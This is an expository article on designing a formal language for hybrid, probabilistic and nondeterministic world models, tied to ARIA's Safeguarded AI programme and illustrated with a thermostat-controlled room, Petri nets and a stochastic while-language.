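# A formal language for world models with discrete, continuous, probabilistic and hybrid dynamics

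## What the language must express and what the 2024 call asked for

A world model is a mathematical description of the part of reality in which an AI system acts, including how the system's actions change it. Scientists and engineers have long written such models, but each field uses its own methods, such as differential equations for a power line, random processes for an epidemic, and networks of queues for a warehouse. Combining models from different fields usually takes a lot of manual work. Most of the software for these models runs simulations, which can show possible outcomes but cannot prove that a particular outcome will never occur.

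In April 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, asked mathematicians to define a formal language, or a small family of languages, in which people and AI systems could write all of these models, connect them and prove things about them. The problem is still open in late 2026. Some researchers look for one general class of model that contains the others, some for one programming language, and some for a framework that can host many languages. One can also argue that existing tools are enough.

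### Why a safety proof needs a world model

The 2024 call came out of an approach to AI safety that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls guaranteed safe AI. The paper defines such a system as one with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable) and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the model.

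The world model is needed because most safety properties are about outcomes. Suppose an AI controller runs the heating of a room. A proof about the controller alone can establish that it sends the "on" signal whenever its sensor reads below 18 degrees. But whether the room stays warm also depends on the heater, the walls and the weather, so it can't be established by reasoning only about the controller's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, accepts that input-output specifications are enough for some properties, such as robustness to small malicious changes in the input, "but not any physical kind of safety". A sample specification in the thesis requires that the probability of someone coming to harm under the AI controller, who would not have come to harm had the controller done nothing, stay below one in ten thousand. Evaluating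 it requires running the world model twice, once with the controller acting and once with it doing nothing.

David "davidad" Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, planned a workflow called the gatekeeper. AI systems help human experts write the model and the specification. Another AI system then searches for a certificate, which is a mathematical object that proves a property and is easier to check than to find. A small, simple program checks the certificate, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it. They still have to trust the model, and teams of people must audit it, so Dalrymple wants a language that is "both human-understandable and amenable to formal methods".

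Dalrymple and colleagues include the chance of model error in the calculation, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a perfect guarantee over n steps falls to (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in ten thousand per minute, the guarantee for a day of 1,440 minutes is about 87%. They add that every other way of making AI safe also relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, but someone still has to supply ε, which is itself a claim about the world that the proof does not cover.

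The language also needs an exact semantics, a rule that assigns each expression one precise mathematical meaning. Engineers often manage without one. *A Rewriting-Logic-Based Technique for Modeling Thermal Systems* (2010) reports that Modelica, a widely used language for physical systems, had no formal semantics, so the meaning of a model depended on the simulation tool. In *The Mathematical Foundations of Physical Systems Modeling Languages* (2020), Benveniste, Caillaud and Malandain found that tools for languages of this kind handle some models with mode changes well and others badly, with no clear boundary between the two. The lack of an exact semantics is a nuisance in simulation but much worse in a proof, since two people could accept the same certificate and disagree about what it proves.

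### A heated room

A room has temperature T and a heater controlled by a thermostat. With the heater on, the temperature follows T' = 0.1(30 − T), where T' is its rate of change in degrees per minute, so the room drifts towards 30 degrees. With the heater off, it follows T' = 0.1(10 − T) and drifts towards 10. The thermostat switches the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 22.

If the temperature starts at 18 degrees with the heater on, it follows T(t) = 30 − 12e^(−0.1t) and reaches 22 when e^(−0.1t) = 8/12, at t = 10 ln 1.5, or about 4.05 minutes. Cooling from 22 follows T(t) = 10 + 12e^(−0.1t) and takes another 4.05 minutes to reach 18. In a day, the heater completes 177 full cycles and one more heating phase, so it runs for about 722 of the 1,440 minutes.

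The heater can also fail permanently while it is on, after which the room cools as if the heater had been switched off. The modeller knows only that the failure rate λ lies between 0.0001 and 0.001 per minute. For a fixed λ, the heater survives s minutes of running with probability e^(−λs). The chance of a failure within the day is 1 − e^(−0.072), or about 7%, at the lowest rate and 1 − e^(−0.722), or about 51%, at the highest.

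This small example contains most of what makes the language hard to design. The heater's condition is discrete (on, off or failed), while the temperature is continuous. Together they form a hybrid system, whose state changes continuously within a mode and jumps when the mode changes. A trajectory is one possible course of the state over time. As long as nothing breaks, this room has only one trajectory, a slightly curved zigzag between 18 and 22.

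The standard way to write such a system down is a hybrid automaton. In the version of Assouramou and Desharnais (2011), in *Analysis of Non-Linear Probabilistic Hybrid Systems*, it consists of:

- a finite set of modes and a finite set of real-valued variables, with the permitted starting states;
- for each mode, a flow condition (here a differential equation) and an invariant that must hold while the system stays there, such as T ≤ 22 for "on";
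- a set of transitions between modes, each with a precondition and a rule for what happens to the variables.

Their running example resembles the heated room. It is a thermostat with the modes on, off and down. When the thermostat signals the radiator to turn on, the radiator may come on or the whole system may go down. Their first version is nondeterministic, meaning that several outcomes are possible and the model assigns them no probabilities. They then define a probabilistic automaton, in which a distribution governs the outcome of a transition. This makes the system stochastic, meaning that its behavior follows probabilities specified in the model. The heated room requires slightly more, because its heater can fail at any time during a heating phase, not only at the moment of switching. A hybrid system in which flows, jump times or jump targets can be random is a stochastic hybrid system.

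Nondeterminism is common in hybrid automata even when nothing breaks. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) says, in discussing a thermostat, that all dynamics compatible with the automaton's conditions are possible; a thermostat that switches somewhere between 17.5 and 18.5 degrees would have infinitely many trajectories. In the heated room, the nondeterminism is in the value of λ. Each value gives an ordinary stochastic model, but we have no probability distribution for the true value.

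Theory for that situation exists in simpler settings. Krak, De Bock and Siebes (2016), in *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, study random jumps between finitely many states when the modeller can only bound the rates. They keep every process that fits the bounds and compute the lowest and highest value of each probability over that set. A set of probability distributions used in place of a single one is called an imprecise probability. The rates may vary with time or with the history of the process as long as they stay within their bounds. If we count only running time, the heater is such a chain with two states, working and failed. The probability bounds remain 7% and 51%, because the chance of survival depends only on the total rate accumulated over the 722 minutes.

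Replacing the set with a neutral distribution over λ would mean choosing among several candidates, and the modeller has no evidence for that choice. If λ is uniformly distributed between its bounds, the chance of failure within the day is 32%; if the logarithm of λ is uniformly distributed, the chance is 23%. Dalrymple gives this problem, in more abstract terms, as the essential reason for keeping nondeterminism: not every space of possibilities comes with a probability measure, or even with a natural notion of "uniform" from which to build one. Human behaviour is another reason. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling it as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification against each of them. The model of the room could then include an occupant who may open the window, without any theory of why people open windows.

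### What ARIA asked for

Two workshops preceded the call, in December 2023 and on 4 and 5 March 2024. *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024), which covers the March meeting, explains why the organisers did not adopt an existing language. It names Modelica and DTDL, the Digital Twins Definition Language, which engineers use to describe computer counterparts of physical equipment. It says neither can adequately express probabilistic models of real systems or manage versions of them, let alone hold proofs about neural controllers. The report gives this judgement in one sentence, without a worked comparison. The point about proofs is easy to see for the heated room, but the report does not consider how far one could get by extending a language that engineers already know.

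Participants had by then made some progress on uncertainty. A monad describes mathematically one kind of effect, such as randomness or choice, and how to chain steps that have that effect. In the thesis, Dalrymple had complained that the known monads combining probability, nondeterminism and partiality were not commutative, which means roughly that the order of two independent steps could change the result. In March Dalrymple reported that the community had found a commutative monad for probability and nondeterminism.

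ARIA published the call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), on 11 April 2024. It covered TA1.1, the theory part of the programme. ARIA wanted the language to express "many, if not all" of the systems on its list, which is more a wish than a strict requirement. The table groups these systems and gives games their own row, although ARIA lists them under Markov processes.

| Family | Members on the list | What they describe |
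|---|---|---|
| Petri nets | Petri nets in general | Tokens that move between places when events occur, as in a workflow |
| Differential equations | Ordinary, partial, stochastic, stochastic partial, random, jump-diffusion | Quantities that change continuously, with or without noise and sudden jumps |
| Markov processes | Discrete- and continuous-time chains, decision processes, Markov automata | Systems whose next move depends only on the present state |
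| Games | Open games, n-player stochastic games, decentralised decision processes with partial observation, mean-field games | Several decision-makers who affect one another |
| Hybrid systems | Generalised stochastic hybrid systems | Flows, jumps and randomness together, as in the heated room |
| Probabilistic models | Bayesian networks, causal models, factor graphs, probabilistic programs and logic programs, diffusion models | Dependence between uncertain quantities; large language models count as probabilistic programs |

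The partial differential equations are probably the most demanding entry. If the model tracks the temperature at every point of the room, its state is a function rather than a single number. Dalrymple wanted to allow such infinite-dimensional states and to require only that the state space be σ-compact, a union of countably many compact pieces. The real line meets this condition, but the usual infinite-dimensional function spaces do not under their ordinary notion of distance. Some of them do under a weaker notion of closeness, so even the thesis's most permissive condition leaves open which notion to use.

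ARIA wanted world models to combine stochasticity, nondeterminism and partiality. Partiality means that a process may produce no result, for instance because the thermostat's software hangs. In its call, ARIA mentioned credal sets as a baseline for combining stochasticity and nondeterminism. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. A controller counts as correct only if the probability of harm stays within the agreed limit for every model in the class. If the limit on heater failures were 10% per day, the heated room would fail this test, although it would pass at the lowest failure rate.

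The language should also be compositional, so that one can work out the behaviour of a whole from its parts and the way they connect. ARIA asked for three ways of connecting models, and stressed that the models might be of different kinds:

- as alternative modes with transitions between them, like the heater's on, off and failed;
- side by side, with an interface on which they must agree, like two rooms that exchange heat through a wall;
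- from output to input, where the behaviour of one system sets the parameters of another, as when a weather model supplies the 10 degrees towards which the room cools.

Users should then be able to state and prove three relations between models: exact simulation, where one model can match every move of another; sound abstraction, where a coarser model includes every behaviour of the finer one; and approximation within a stated distance. Sound abstraction is important in practice because it makes hard models checkable. Assouramou and Desharnais use it when they replace a differential equation with upper and lower bounds on the rate of change. Any safety property that holds for the resulting model also holds for the original. In the heated room, between 18 and 22 degrees, the temperature always rises or falls by 0.8 to 1.2 degrees per minute. If we replace the equation with these bounds, each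 phase lasts between 3.3 and 5 minutes, and the chance of a failure within the day is between about 6% and 58%. This range contains the true range of 7% to 51% and is wider, but we can find it without solving the equation.

The call required version control. A small change to one component should lead to a small change in the whole system and its certificates, and updating them should take little work. Suppose new data lowers the highest failure rate to 0.0005 per minute. The upper bound falls to about 30%, but the argument that the heater runs for 722 minutes still holds, so a good system would not recheck it. ARIA also asked that the language support at least two kinds of certificate and handle a neural network of a hundred million parameters without treating it as a black box.

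The 2024 call states, "We are more concerned with description length than computational complexity." On this view, a one-page model that takes a week to analyse is preferable to a fast one that nobody can read. This priority follows from the gatekeeper plan, in which people must audit the model while machines do the searching. It is in some tension with the call's other demand, for representations that are "computationally practicable", and the call gives no rule for balancing the two.

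All of this work was to produce a single dissertation-length document defining the languages, with one researcher as lead author. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and estimated £1.9 million for a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026. It hoped that, in the best case, the result would be as influential as the relational model, which Edgar Codd published in 1970. That model represents data as tables with an exact algebra for combining them, and it led to the query language SQL. Codd could prescribe one simple structure for all data, whereas ARIA started from about two dozen existing kinds of model and wanted to keep most of them.

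The rest of the programme was to build on the definition. TA1.2 would implement it as working software, and TA1.3 would design an interface for human users. TA2 would train AI systems to write models and find proofs in it, and TA3 would apply it to problems such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA opened TA1.1 first because, the call said, "the bulk of our programme thesis depends on" whether it gained traction. ARIA had expected to make 10 to 16 awards. Its page on the funded teams, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 projects, on subjects from Petri nets with several modes to the foundations of probabilistic programming. In May 2026, after the programme changed course, Ammann's revised programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, still described the reference definition as something to deliver.

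## One general class of model that contains the others

The most direct way to build a common language is to choose one very general kind of model and translate every other kind into it. With 24 kinds of model, this takes 24 translations, instead of the 552 needed to translate each kind into every other. Mathematicians then have to define the semantics only once, and a proof method for the general class applies to everything translated into it. The natural candidate is the stochastic hybrid system, since most entries on ARIA's list change continuously, in discrete jumps, or in either way at random.

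### From hybrid automata to stochastic hybrid systems

The starting point is the hybrid automaton, with its modes, flows and invariants. The guard is a transition's precondition, and the reset is its rule for the variables. The heated room looks like this:

| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Transitions out |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | T' = 0.1(30 − T) | T ≤ 22 | To "off" when T = 22; to "failed" at any time |
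| Off | T' = 0.1(10 − T) | T ≥ 18 | To "on" when T = 18 |
| Failed | T' = 0.1(10 − T) | None | None |

Every reset here leaves T unchanged. The invariant forces the thermostat to act, because the room can't stay in "on" once T reaches 22. The automaton allows the heater to fail but doesn't force it to. The heater may fail in the first minute or never, and the automaton assigns no probability to either.

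In 1984 Mark Davis introduced piecewise-deterministic Markov processes, which add random jump times. The state still follows a differential equation between jumps, but it can now also jump spontaneously, at a rate λ(x) that may depend on the current state x. The probability of no spontaneous jump before time t is exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(x_s) ds). A jump also occurs when the state hits the boundary of its mode. In both cases, the new state is drawn from a probability distribution Q that depends on where the jump started. In the heated room, at the highest failure rate, each heating phase of 4.05 minutes has a 0.4% chance of ending in a failure. Otherwise T reaches 22, where Q gives probability 1 to switching to "off".

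Under the Markov condition, the future depends only on the present state, but a modeller can still account for the past by adding variables to that state. For example, if an old heater fails more often than a new one, the modeller can add the heater's age, which grows by one minute per minute.

Manuela Bujorianu and John Lygeros developed a more general class, generalised stochastic hybrid systems (GSHS), which is the only hybrid entry on ARIA's list. Everdij and Blom (2010) give the definition in *Bisimulation Relations Between Automata, Stochastic Differential Equations and Petri Nets*. Within a mode, the state follows dX = f(X)dt + g(X)dB, where f is the ordinary flow, B is Brownian motion (the standard model of continuous random fluctuation) and g sets its strength. For example, the temperature T of a draughty room with a working heater could follow dT = 0.1(30 − T)dt + 0.2dB, which makes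 the time at which the room reaches 22 degrees unpredictable. Jumps work as in Davis's processes, and the reset may draw the new values at random.

Several familiar models come out of this definition when parts of it are switched off:

| Model | Modes | Continuous state | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differential equation | One | Follows f, with g = 0 | None |
| Stochastic differential equation | One | Follows f and g | None |
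| Jump-diffusion | One | Follows f and g | At rate λ(x); Q changes x |
| Continuous-time Markov chain | One per state | None | From i at the total rate of leaving i; Q picks the next state in proportion to the individual rates |
| Discrete-time Markov chain | One per state | A clock | When the clock reaches 1; Q picks the next state and sets the clock to 0 |
| Davis's processes | Any number | Follows f, with g = 0 | All kinds |

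The definition requires the flows to be smooth enough for the equations to have a unique solution, and the expected number of jumps in any finite time to be finite. The second condition excludes a thermostat that switches both on and off at exactly 20 degrees, because it would switch endlessly without any time passing. Under these conditions every GSHS is a well-defined random process, which gives it the exact semantics required for a proof.

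### Petri nets as a way of writing the models down

A model can belong to a general class and still be impractical to write in that class's form. For example, ten heated rooms with three modes each form a single GSHS with 3^10 = 59,049 modes, and no auditor will read a list that long.

Petri nets avoid listing every combination of room states. A net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and put tokens in others. A room needs three places (on, off and failed) and one token that moves among them, so ten rooms need thirty places. Researchers at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory extended these nets in the early 2000s to calculate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure by observation. Their stochastically and dynamically coloured Petri nets (SDCPNs) attach a vector of real numbers, called a colour, to a token. In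 the heated room, the colour is the temperature. While the token stays in a place, its colour follows a stochastic differential equation. Some transitions fire when the colour reaches a boundary, such as 22 degrees, some fire after a random delay, and some fire immediately.

Everdij and Blom explain that, under a few conditions, SDCPNs and GSHS are bisimilar, meaning that one can convert either into the other and obtain a random process with the same probabilities. This lets modellers draw a system as a compact net and analyse it mathematically as a GSHS. Everdij and Blom illustrate the conversion with an aircraft whose engine and navigation system fail and recover independently. If either is down, the aircraft follows a different flight equation. They draw a small net for each part and connect these into one net with seven places. To get the GSHS, they list every reachable arrangement of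 tokens and drop those that last no time, which leaves eight modes. If the engine fails at rate a and the navigation system at rate b, the mode in which both work has a jump rate of a + b, and a jump from it is an engine failure with probability a/(a + b).

This result is the best evidence for the one-class view, since it connects a readable notation to a class of models with an exact meaning. But the nets contain no nondeterminism. When several transitions become possible at the same instant and exclude one another, the rules give every permitted combination the same probability. The modeller of the heater had no evidence for this kind of neutral distribution.

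Dalrymple's call listed these nets among the approaches it welcomed, and the programme has since made them a central investment. ARIA's *SDCPNs* (2026), a post of 3 September on the programme's notebook, builds one up from a plain net, using the example of a supplier who refills customers' tanks of liquid nitrogen. In one version, the supplier sends a tanker after the customer has drawn eight units. Some nitrogen also boils off, so the tank can run dry before the count reaches eight, and then no event in the model can restart the customer's production line. The plain net has finitely many reachable states, so a search through all of them finds this deadlock. The full version tracks the level and pressure as real numbers, which makes it much more realistic but rules out that kind of search. ARIA describes formal guarantees for models with continuous state and random dynamics as "an open research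 problem". For now, the nets can be simulated, and sampling methods can estimate probabilities as small as one in a billion without billions of runs, but a gatekeeper can't treat these estimates as proofs.

### Building large nets from small ones

The developers of SDCPNs wanted from the start to assemble large models from small ones. The air-traffic research project behind Hybridge's *Distributed Control and Stochastic Analysis of Hybrid Systems* sought a formalism for both specifying and analysing stochastic hybrid systems compositionally, powerful enough to cover at least Davis's processes. *Compositional Specification of a Multi-agent System*, by Everdij, Klompstra and colleagues, addressed specification for SDCPNs by introducing a hierarchy from local nets to the complete one and removing duplicated arcs and cluttered connections. These changes make a large diagram manageable, but they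 don't let anyone prove a property of each component separately and then combine the proofs.

ARIA is funding Jade Master, Dylan Braithwaite, Timotej Tomandl and Sean Watters to try to close this gap. *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, the team's fundraising page on Manifund, puts ARIA's funding at £279,000. The team has developed a first method for checking SDCPNs by random sampling, and Petrinaut, the programme's software for drawing and running the nets, already uses it. Master's list of next steps includes developing "compositionality theorems to manage their state space explosion", so the kind of compositionality that matters for proofs is still a goal, although the project description already calls the nets compositional.

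The published mathematics supports the more cautious reading. Master and Moeller (2025), in *Colored Petri Nets are Monoidal Double Functors*, study coloured nets without time, probability or differential equations. They treat the bare net as syntax and the colours as its meaning. In their example, a vending machine has a single transition, "buy", and a table lists the ways it can fire. In one row, a 50-cent coin becomes a candy bar and 25 cents of change. They show that this assignment of meaning preserves both ways of combining steps, one after another and side by side. They also prove that "unfolding", which replaces each coloured place with one plain place per colour, preserves all sequences of steps. For the heated room, unfolding would create a separate place for every possible temperature, so the theorem gives no practical way to analyse it. They offer only a conjecture about nets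 with open connections, which one could plug together, and name a full treatment of SDCPNs as an aim.

### Modelica, Modest and ULTIMATE

Engineers already build hybrid models without probability in Modelica, one of the languages that the organisers of the ARIA programme decided not to adopt. Modellers write equations without fixing which variables determine the others. For example, the law for heat flow through a wall relates two temperatures and a flow, and the software works out which of the three to solve for. Joining two components adds equations that make the temperatures at the joint equal and the heat flows sum to zero. Modellers use events to describe jumps, such as the heater switching off when T reaches 22.

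Difficulties arise when an event changes which equations hold. Suppose a heated room and an unheated one share a door, and heat passing through it cools the first room by q degrees per minute and warms the second by the same amount. Then T₁' = 0.1(30 − T₁) − q and T₂' = 0.1(10 − T₂) + q. When the door is shut, q = 0, but when it is wide open, the modeller might write T₁ = T₂, which leaves no equation that gives q directly. The software has to differentiate T₁ = T₂ and substitute the expressions for T₁' and T₂', which yields q = 1. If the rooms were at 22 and 16 degrees when the door opened, both temperatures must also jump to 19, as though q had been infinite for an instant. Benveniste and colleagues found that tools handle some mode changes badly because of difficulties like these. A GSHS can represent this system, because the number of variables may differ between modes, but someone must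 first work out the jump.

Modelica also has no construct for a probability distribution over a model's behaviour. Its standard library generates pseudo-random numbers from a seed, so a run can look random, but each seed gives only one trajectory. The model contains no information about the probability of that trajectory for a proof to use.

Modest, which Arnd Hartmanns, Holger Hermanns and others have developed, has what both Modelica and the Markov classes lack. It began as a language for systems with random timing, and an extension added differential equations and differential inclusions, which bound a rate of change instead of fixing it. Its programs can make a random choice with stated weights, leave a choice open, or run several processes in parallel. This is enough to express the heater with its unknown failure rate:

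1. Draw a threshold E from the exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Let a variable h start at zero and grow, while the heater runs, at any rate between 0.0001 and 0.001 per minute.
3. Let the heater fail when h reaches E.

The lowest and highest probabilities of failure within the day are then 7% and 51%, as before. This trick needs care in other models because E is part of the state from the beginning, so a worst-case analysis may include an occupant who opens the window because the heater is about to fail.

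The Modest toolset contains simulators, checkers for finite models and a verifier for hybrid models. The verifier groups random outcomes into bands and treats the exact outcome within a band as an open choice. Suppose the failure rate is 0.0001 per minute, each band covers 100 minutes of running time, and the day has 722 minutes of running time. The day then ends inside the band from 700 to 800. The verifier counts every failure in that band, including those after minute 722, so its upper bound is 7.7% where the true value is 7.0%. Narrower bands give tighter bounds but take more computation.

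ULTIMATE, a project led by Radu Calinescu at the University of York with funding from Dalrymple's programme, combines models in another way. *Verification of Multi Model Stochastic Systems*, which presents the York approach, followed a 2025 preprint and appeared at a software engineering conference in April 2026.

 

*Verification of Multi Model Stochastic Systems* (2026) observes that existing checkers analyse one stochastic model at a time, while many real systems need several that depend on one another. A Markov chain for the heater's failures might supply a probability to a decision model for maintenance, whose repair schedule changes the failure rate. The York framework keeps each model in its own form, whether chain, decision process or game, and verifies them jointly. This weakens the case for a single class, since the team found it worthwhile to manage the dependencies instead of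 merging the models into one. All the kinds of model it names have discrete states, so a modeller would have to divide the room's temperature into bands.

### Undecidability and the reply from certificates

A very general class of models is hard to analyse. Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya proved in 1995 that reachability is undecidable even for simple hybrid automata, which means that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every such automaton, whether it can reach a given state.

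The proof constructs an automaton that simulates a two-counter machine, a program that can only add one to a counter, subtract one, and test for zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine in general whether they halt. The automaton stores a counter value n as a real number x = 2^(−n), so adding one to the counter means halving x, and subtracting one means doubling it. To halve x, the automaton decreases it at rate 2 while a second variable y rises from 0 at rate 1. When x reaches zero, y equals half the old x. Swapping the two rates doubles x instead. The automaton enters its "halt" mode exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for reachability would also solve the halting problem. The original proof needs only ordinary clocks and one variable that can run at two different speeds.

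The construction requires unrealistic precision, since the automaton must distinguish 2^(−100) from 2^(−101) when a counter is at 100. Real systems are noisy, but Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin showed in 2000 that reachability remains undecidable under one natural way of building tolerance for noise into the definition.

Reachability is decidable for some smaller classes, such as timed automata, in which every variable is a clock, and initialised rectangular automata. In an initialised rectangular automaton, each variable's rate lies between constant bounds, and the variable must get a new value from a fixed range whenever its bounds change. The heated room nearly fits this class once we replace its equations with the bounds of 0.8 to 1.2 degrees per minute. The thermostat switches at exactly 18 or 22 degrees, so resetting T to that value changes nothing. A failure can happen at any temperature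 in between, so when one occurs we must reset T to any value from 18 to 22. The resulting model is coarser but still sound, and an algorithm can decide every reachability question about it.

Defenders of a general class can reply that the gatekeeper only needs a checkable certificate for one system, not a solution to the general problem. For the heater, let r be the running time left in the day, which starts at 722 minutes. Define B = 1 − e^(−0.001r) while the heater works and B = 1 once it has failed. While the heater runs, B falls at rate 0.001e^(−0.001r) as r shrinks. A failure raises B by e^(−0.001r) and happens at rate λ. On average, B changes at rate (λ − 0.001)e^(−0.001r), which is never positive as long as λ is at most 0.001. Since B starts at 51% and cannot rise on average, the chance of a failure within the day is at most 51%. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale.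 This one covers every failure rate in the permitted range, and checking it takes a line of algebra.

Certificates can also help with large systems. *Compositional Design of Safety Controllers for Large-scale Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Zaker, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2024) constructs a certificate for each subsystem and combines them by small-gain reasoning. This requires that the subsystems' effects on one another do not grow as they travel round a loop. Rooms that exchange a little heat through a wall are a favourable case, but tightly coupled systems may fail the condition even when they are safe.

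Certificates only partly answer the undecidability objection, because no certificate format can cover every safe hybrid automaton. If one did, a program could run a two-counter machine while searching for a certificate that it never halts. One of the two would eventually succeed, which would solve the halting problem. So a gatekeeper will reject some safe systems or search forever. This limit will not make it approve an unsafe system, and an engineer can often redesign a rejected controller until a certificate exists. Undecidability is also no reason to prefer a rival language, because it affects any language that can express all hybrid automata. The practical drawback of using one general class is that translating a model into it can hide the fact that the problem is easy, unless the software recognises which models belong to a decidable subclass.

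### What stays outside the class

Partial differential equations do not fit, because each mode of a GSHS has finitely many real variables. A modeller can divide a wall into ten layers and track ten temperatures, but then needs a separate proof that the layers approximate the wall closely enough. The purely Markov versions also exclude nondeterminism, so the heater must have a single failure rate rather than a range. Stochastic hybrid automata of the kind Modest uses allow nondeterminism, which makes them the stronger candidate for a general class, but they too have finitely many variables.

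Other entries on ARIA's list lose something when translated into the general class. A structural causal model specifies what would happen if someone intervened, for example by holding a lighter under the thermostat's sensor. Two causal models can produce the same random process when left alone but respond differently to the lighter, so translating them into that process discards the difference. A large language model with a limited context is a Markov chain whose states are sequences of text. Listing its transition probabilities would take an astronomically long table, though the program that computes them is short enough to read.

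## One programming language with differential equations and random sampling

A thermostat, like a language model, has a short program. A loop of a few lines can describe what the thermostat does for a whole year. The program itself could therefore serve as the world model, which fits ARIA's preference for short descriptions over fast computation.

Programs also suit the need for version control if the language has a denotational semantics, which assigns a mathematical function to each piece of a program and builds the function for the whole program from those alone. If an engineer rewrites the heater's code without changing the mathematical function assigned to it, every proof about the house remains valid.

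### Hybrid programs and probabilistic programs

André Platzer's differential dynamic logic, published in 2008, treats a hybrid system as a program. Its programs contain assignments, tests, nondeterministic choices, repetition, and differential equations that may run for any length of time while a stated condition holds. The formula [p]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program p. For a room whose heater never breaks, φ could be 18 ≤ T ≤ 22, where T is the temperature. With the heater on, T rises, so it cannot fall below 18, and the condition T ≤ 22 ends the phase before the room gets too hot. The cooling phase uses the same argument with the directions reversed, and neither phase requires solving the differential equation. The logic has no probabilities, so if the heater can fail, one can prove that the room might get cold but not how likely that is.

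Probabilistic programs draw random values. In 1979, Dexter Kozen gave them a semantics in which the meaning of a program is the probability distribution of its results. Such programs model dice and noisy sensors well, but ordinary probabilistic languages have no construct for a quantity that changes continuously between two steps.

Neves, Proença and Souza (2025), in *An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation*, join the two lines of work in a deliberately small language. It has three basic instructions:

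- `x := e` gives x the value of an expression;
- `x := unif(0,1)` draws x uniformly between 0 and 1;
- `x' = e for d` lets x follow a differential equation for exactly d units of time (several variables can flow together).

Programs combine differential equations and random sampling with sequencing, `if` and `while`. They can sample from other distributions by transforming uniform samples. For example, if x is uniform, −ln(x)/λ has an exponential distribution with rate λ, and the language abbreviates this draw to `exp(lambda)`.

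The heated room, with a fixed failure rate of 0.0005 per minute of running, looks like this:

```
T := 18 ; failed := 0 ;
d := 10 * ln(1.5) ;
life := exp(0.0005) ;
while d <= life do {
    T' = 0.1 * (30 - T) for d ;
    T' = 0.1 * (10 - T) for d ;
    life := life - d
} ;
T' = 0.1 * (30 - T) for life ;
failed := 1 ;
T' = 0.1 * (10 - T) for 1440
```

The variable `life` holds the heater's remaining running time. Each pass through the loop is one heating phase and one cooling phase of 4.05 minutes. When the remaining life is shorter than a phase, the heater fails partway through and the room cools from then on. At minute 1,440, `failed` equals 1 with a probability of about 30%.

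### The two semantics and the adequacy theorem

The interpreter extends an earlier tool called Lince and follows step-by-step rules. The user names a moment, such as minute 1,440, and the interpreter counts down from it as the differential equations use up time. When no time is left, the run stops and returns the current state, so even a program with an endless loop gives an answer. Randomness comes from an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, drawn before the run begins.

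The denotational semantics describes the same programs without steps. It takes a starting state and a time t, and returns a distribution over outcomes in which the program has either finished, with some time left for the next instruction, or run out of time in the middle. For a fixed starting state, this distribution changes with t, and Neves and colleagues call the result a Markov process. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing probability is the chance that the program hits an error or loops forever without reaching time t. This is the partiality that ARIA asked for. The definition of a GSHS excludes the thermostat that switches endlessly at exactly 20 degrees, but this semantics gives it a meaning, with a total probability of 0.

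The adequacy theorem shows that the two semantics agree. If the numbers on the list are independent and uniform, the outcomes of the step-by-step rules have exactly the distribution that the denotational semantics assigns. The unused part of the list also stays uniform and independent of the state, so the next piece of the program can safely draw from it. A proof about the mathematical meaning therefore applies to the rules that the interpreter implements, though it may not hold exactly on a computer, because the rules use exact real numbers and a computer rounds them.

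The paper's largest example is a cruise controller. A stationary car starts 50 metres behind another that travels at 10 metres per second. Every second, the follower either accelerates or brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It accelerates only if it could still brake afterwards without hitting the leader. If the leader's speed is constant, the follower gets as close as this rule permits. In a second version, the leader picks a random acceleration between −1 and 1 each second. The follower can still guarantee safety by assuming −1 every time, but this leaves a larger gap. In a third version, each decision lasts one second plus an exponentially distributed delay averaging an eighth of a second. The delay can be arbitrarily long, so there is no worst case to assume. Neves and colleagues ran this version 50 times with the original braking rule and found that collisions were rare but did happen.

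Fifty runs can reveal a bad controller, but they are too few to certify that a controller is safe. Even if none had ended in a collision, a true collision probability of 5.8% would be compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. Supporting the limit of one in ten thousand from Dalrymple's sample specification would take about 30,000 runs without a collision. The denotational semantics is supposed to make proofs possible instead, but the paper has no proof rules for safety properties yet, and its team is working on them.

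The semantics also defines a distance between programs. Running further code never increases this distance, so the total error is at most the sum of the errors in successive pieces. This is close to the "approximation within a stated distance" on ARIA's list. However, the distance used, total variation, is too strict for many physical systems. Two rooms at 20 and 20.001 degrees are as far apart as two rooms at 0 and 40, because in both cases the distributions do not overlap.

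### What the grammar leaves out

The program for the heated room depends on a calculation the modeller did beforehand, because the language can run an equation for 4.05 minutes but not until T reaches 22. A modeller who can't solve the equation has to run it in small steps and test T after each one, which lets T slightly overshoot 22. Neves and colleagues warn that choosing suitable step sizes can be as hard as working with the continuous model.

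A program also can't give the failure rate as a range; it must set the rate or draw it from a distribution. One partial workaround is to leave the rate as an unset variable `lambda`. The semantics then gives one distribution for each starting value of `lambda`, and a calculation outside the language can find the lowest and highest probability of failure. This works for an unknown constant, but not for an occupant who may open the window at any moment, because that requires unknown choices during the run.

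The language also lacks stochastic differential equations. A program can approximate the draughty room, dT = 0.1(30 − T)dt + 0.2dB, by adding a random kick with standard deviation 0.2√h every h minutes, but that the approximation is good must be proved outside the language. Neves and colleagues leave these equations to future work, along with conditioning, which updates probabilities on observed data.

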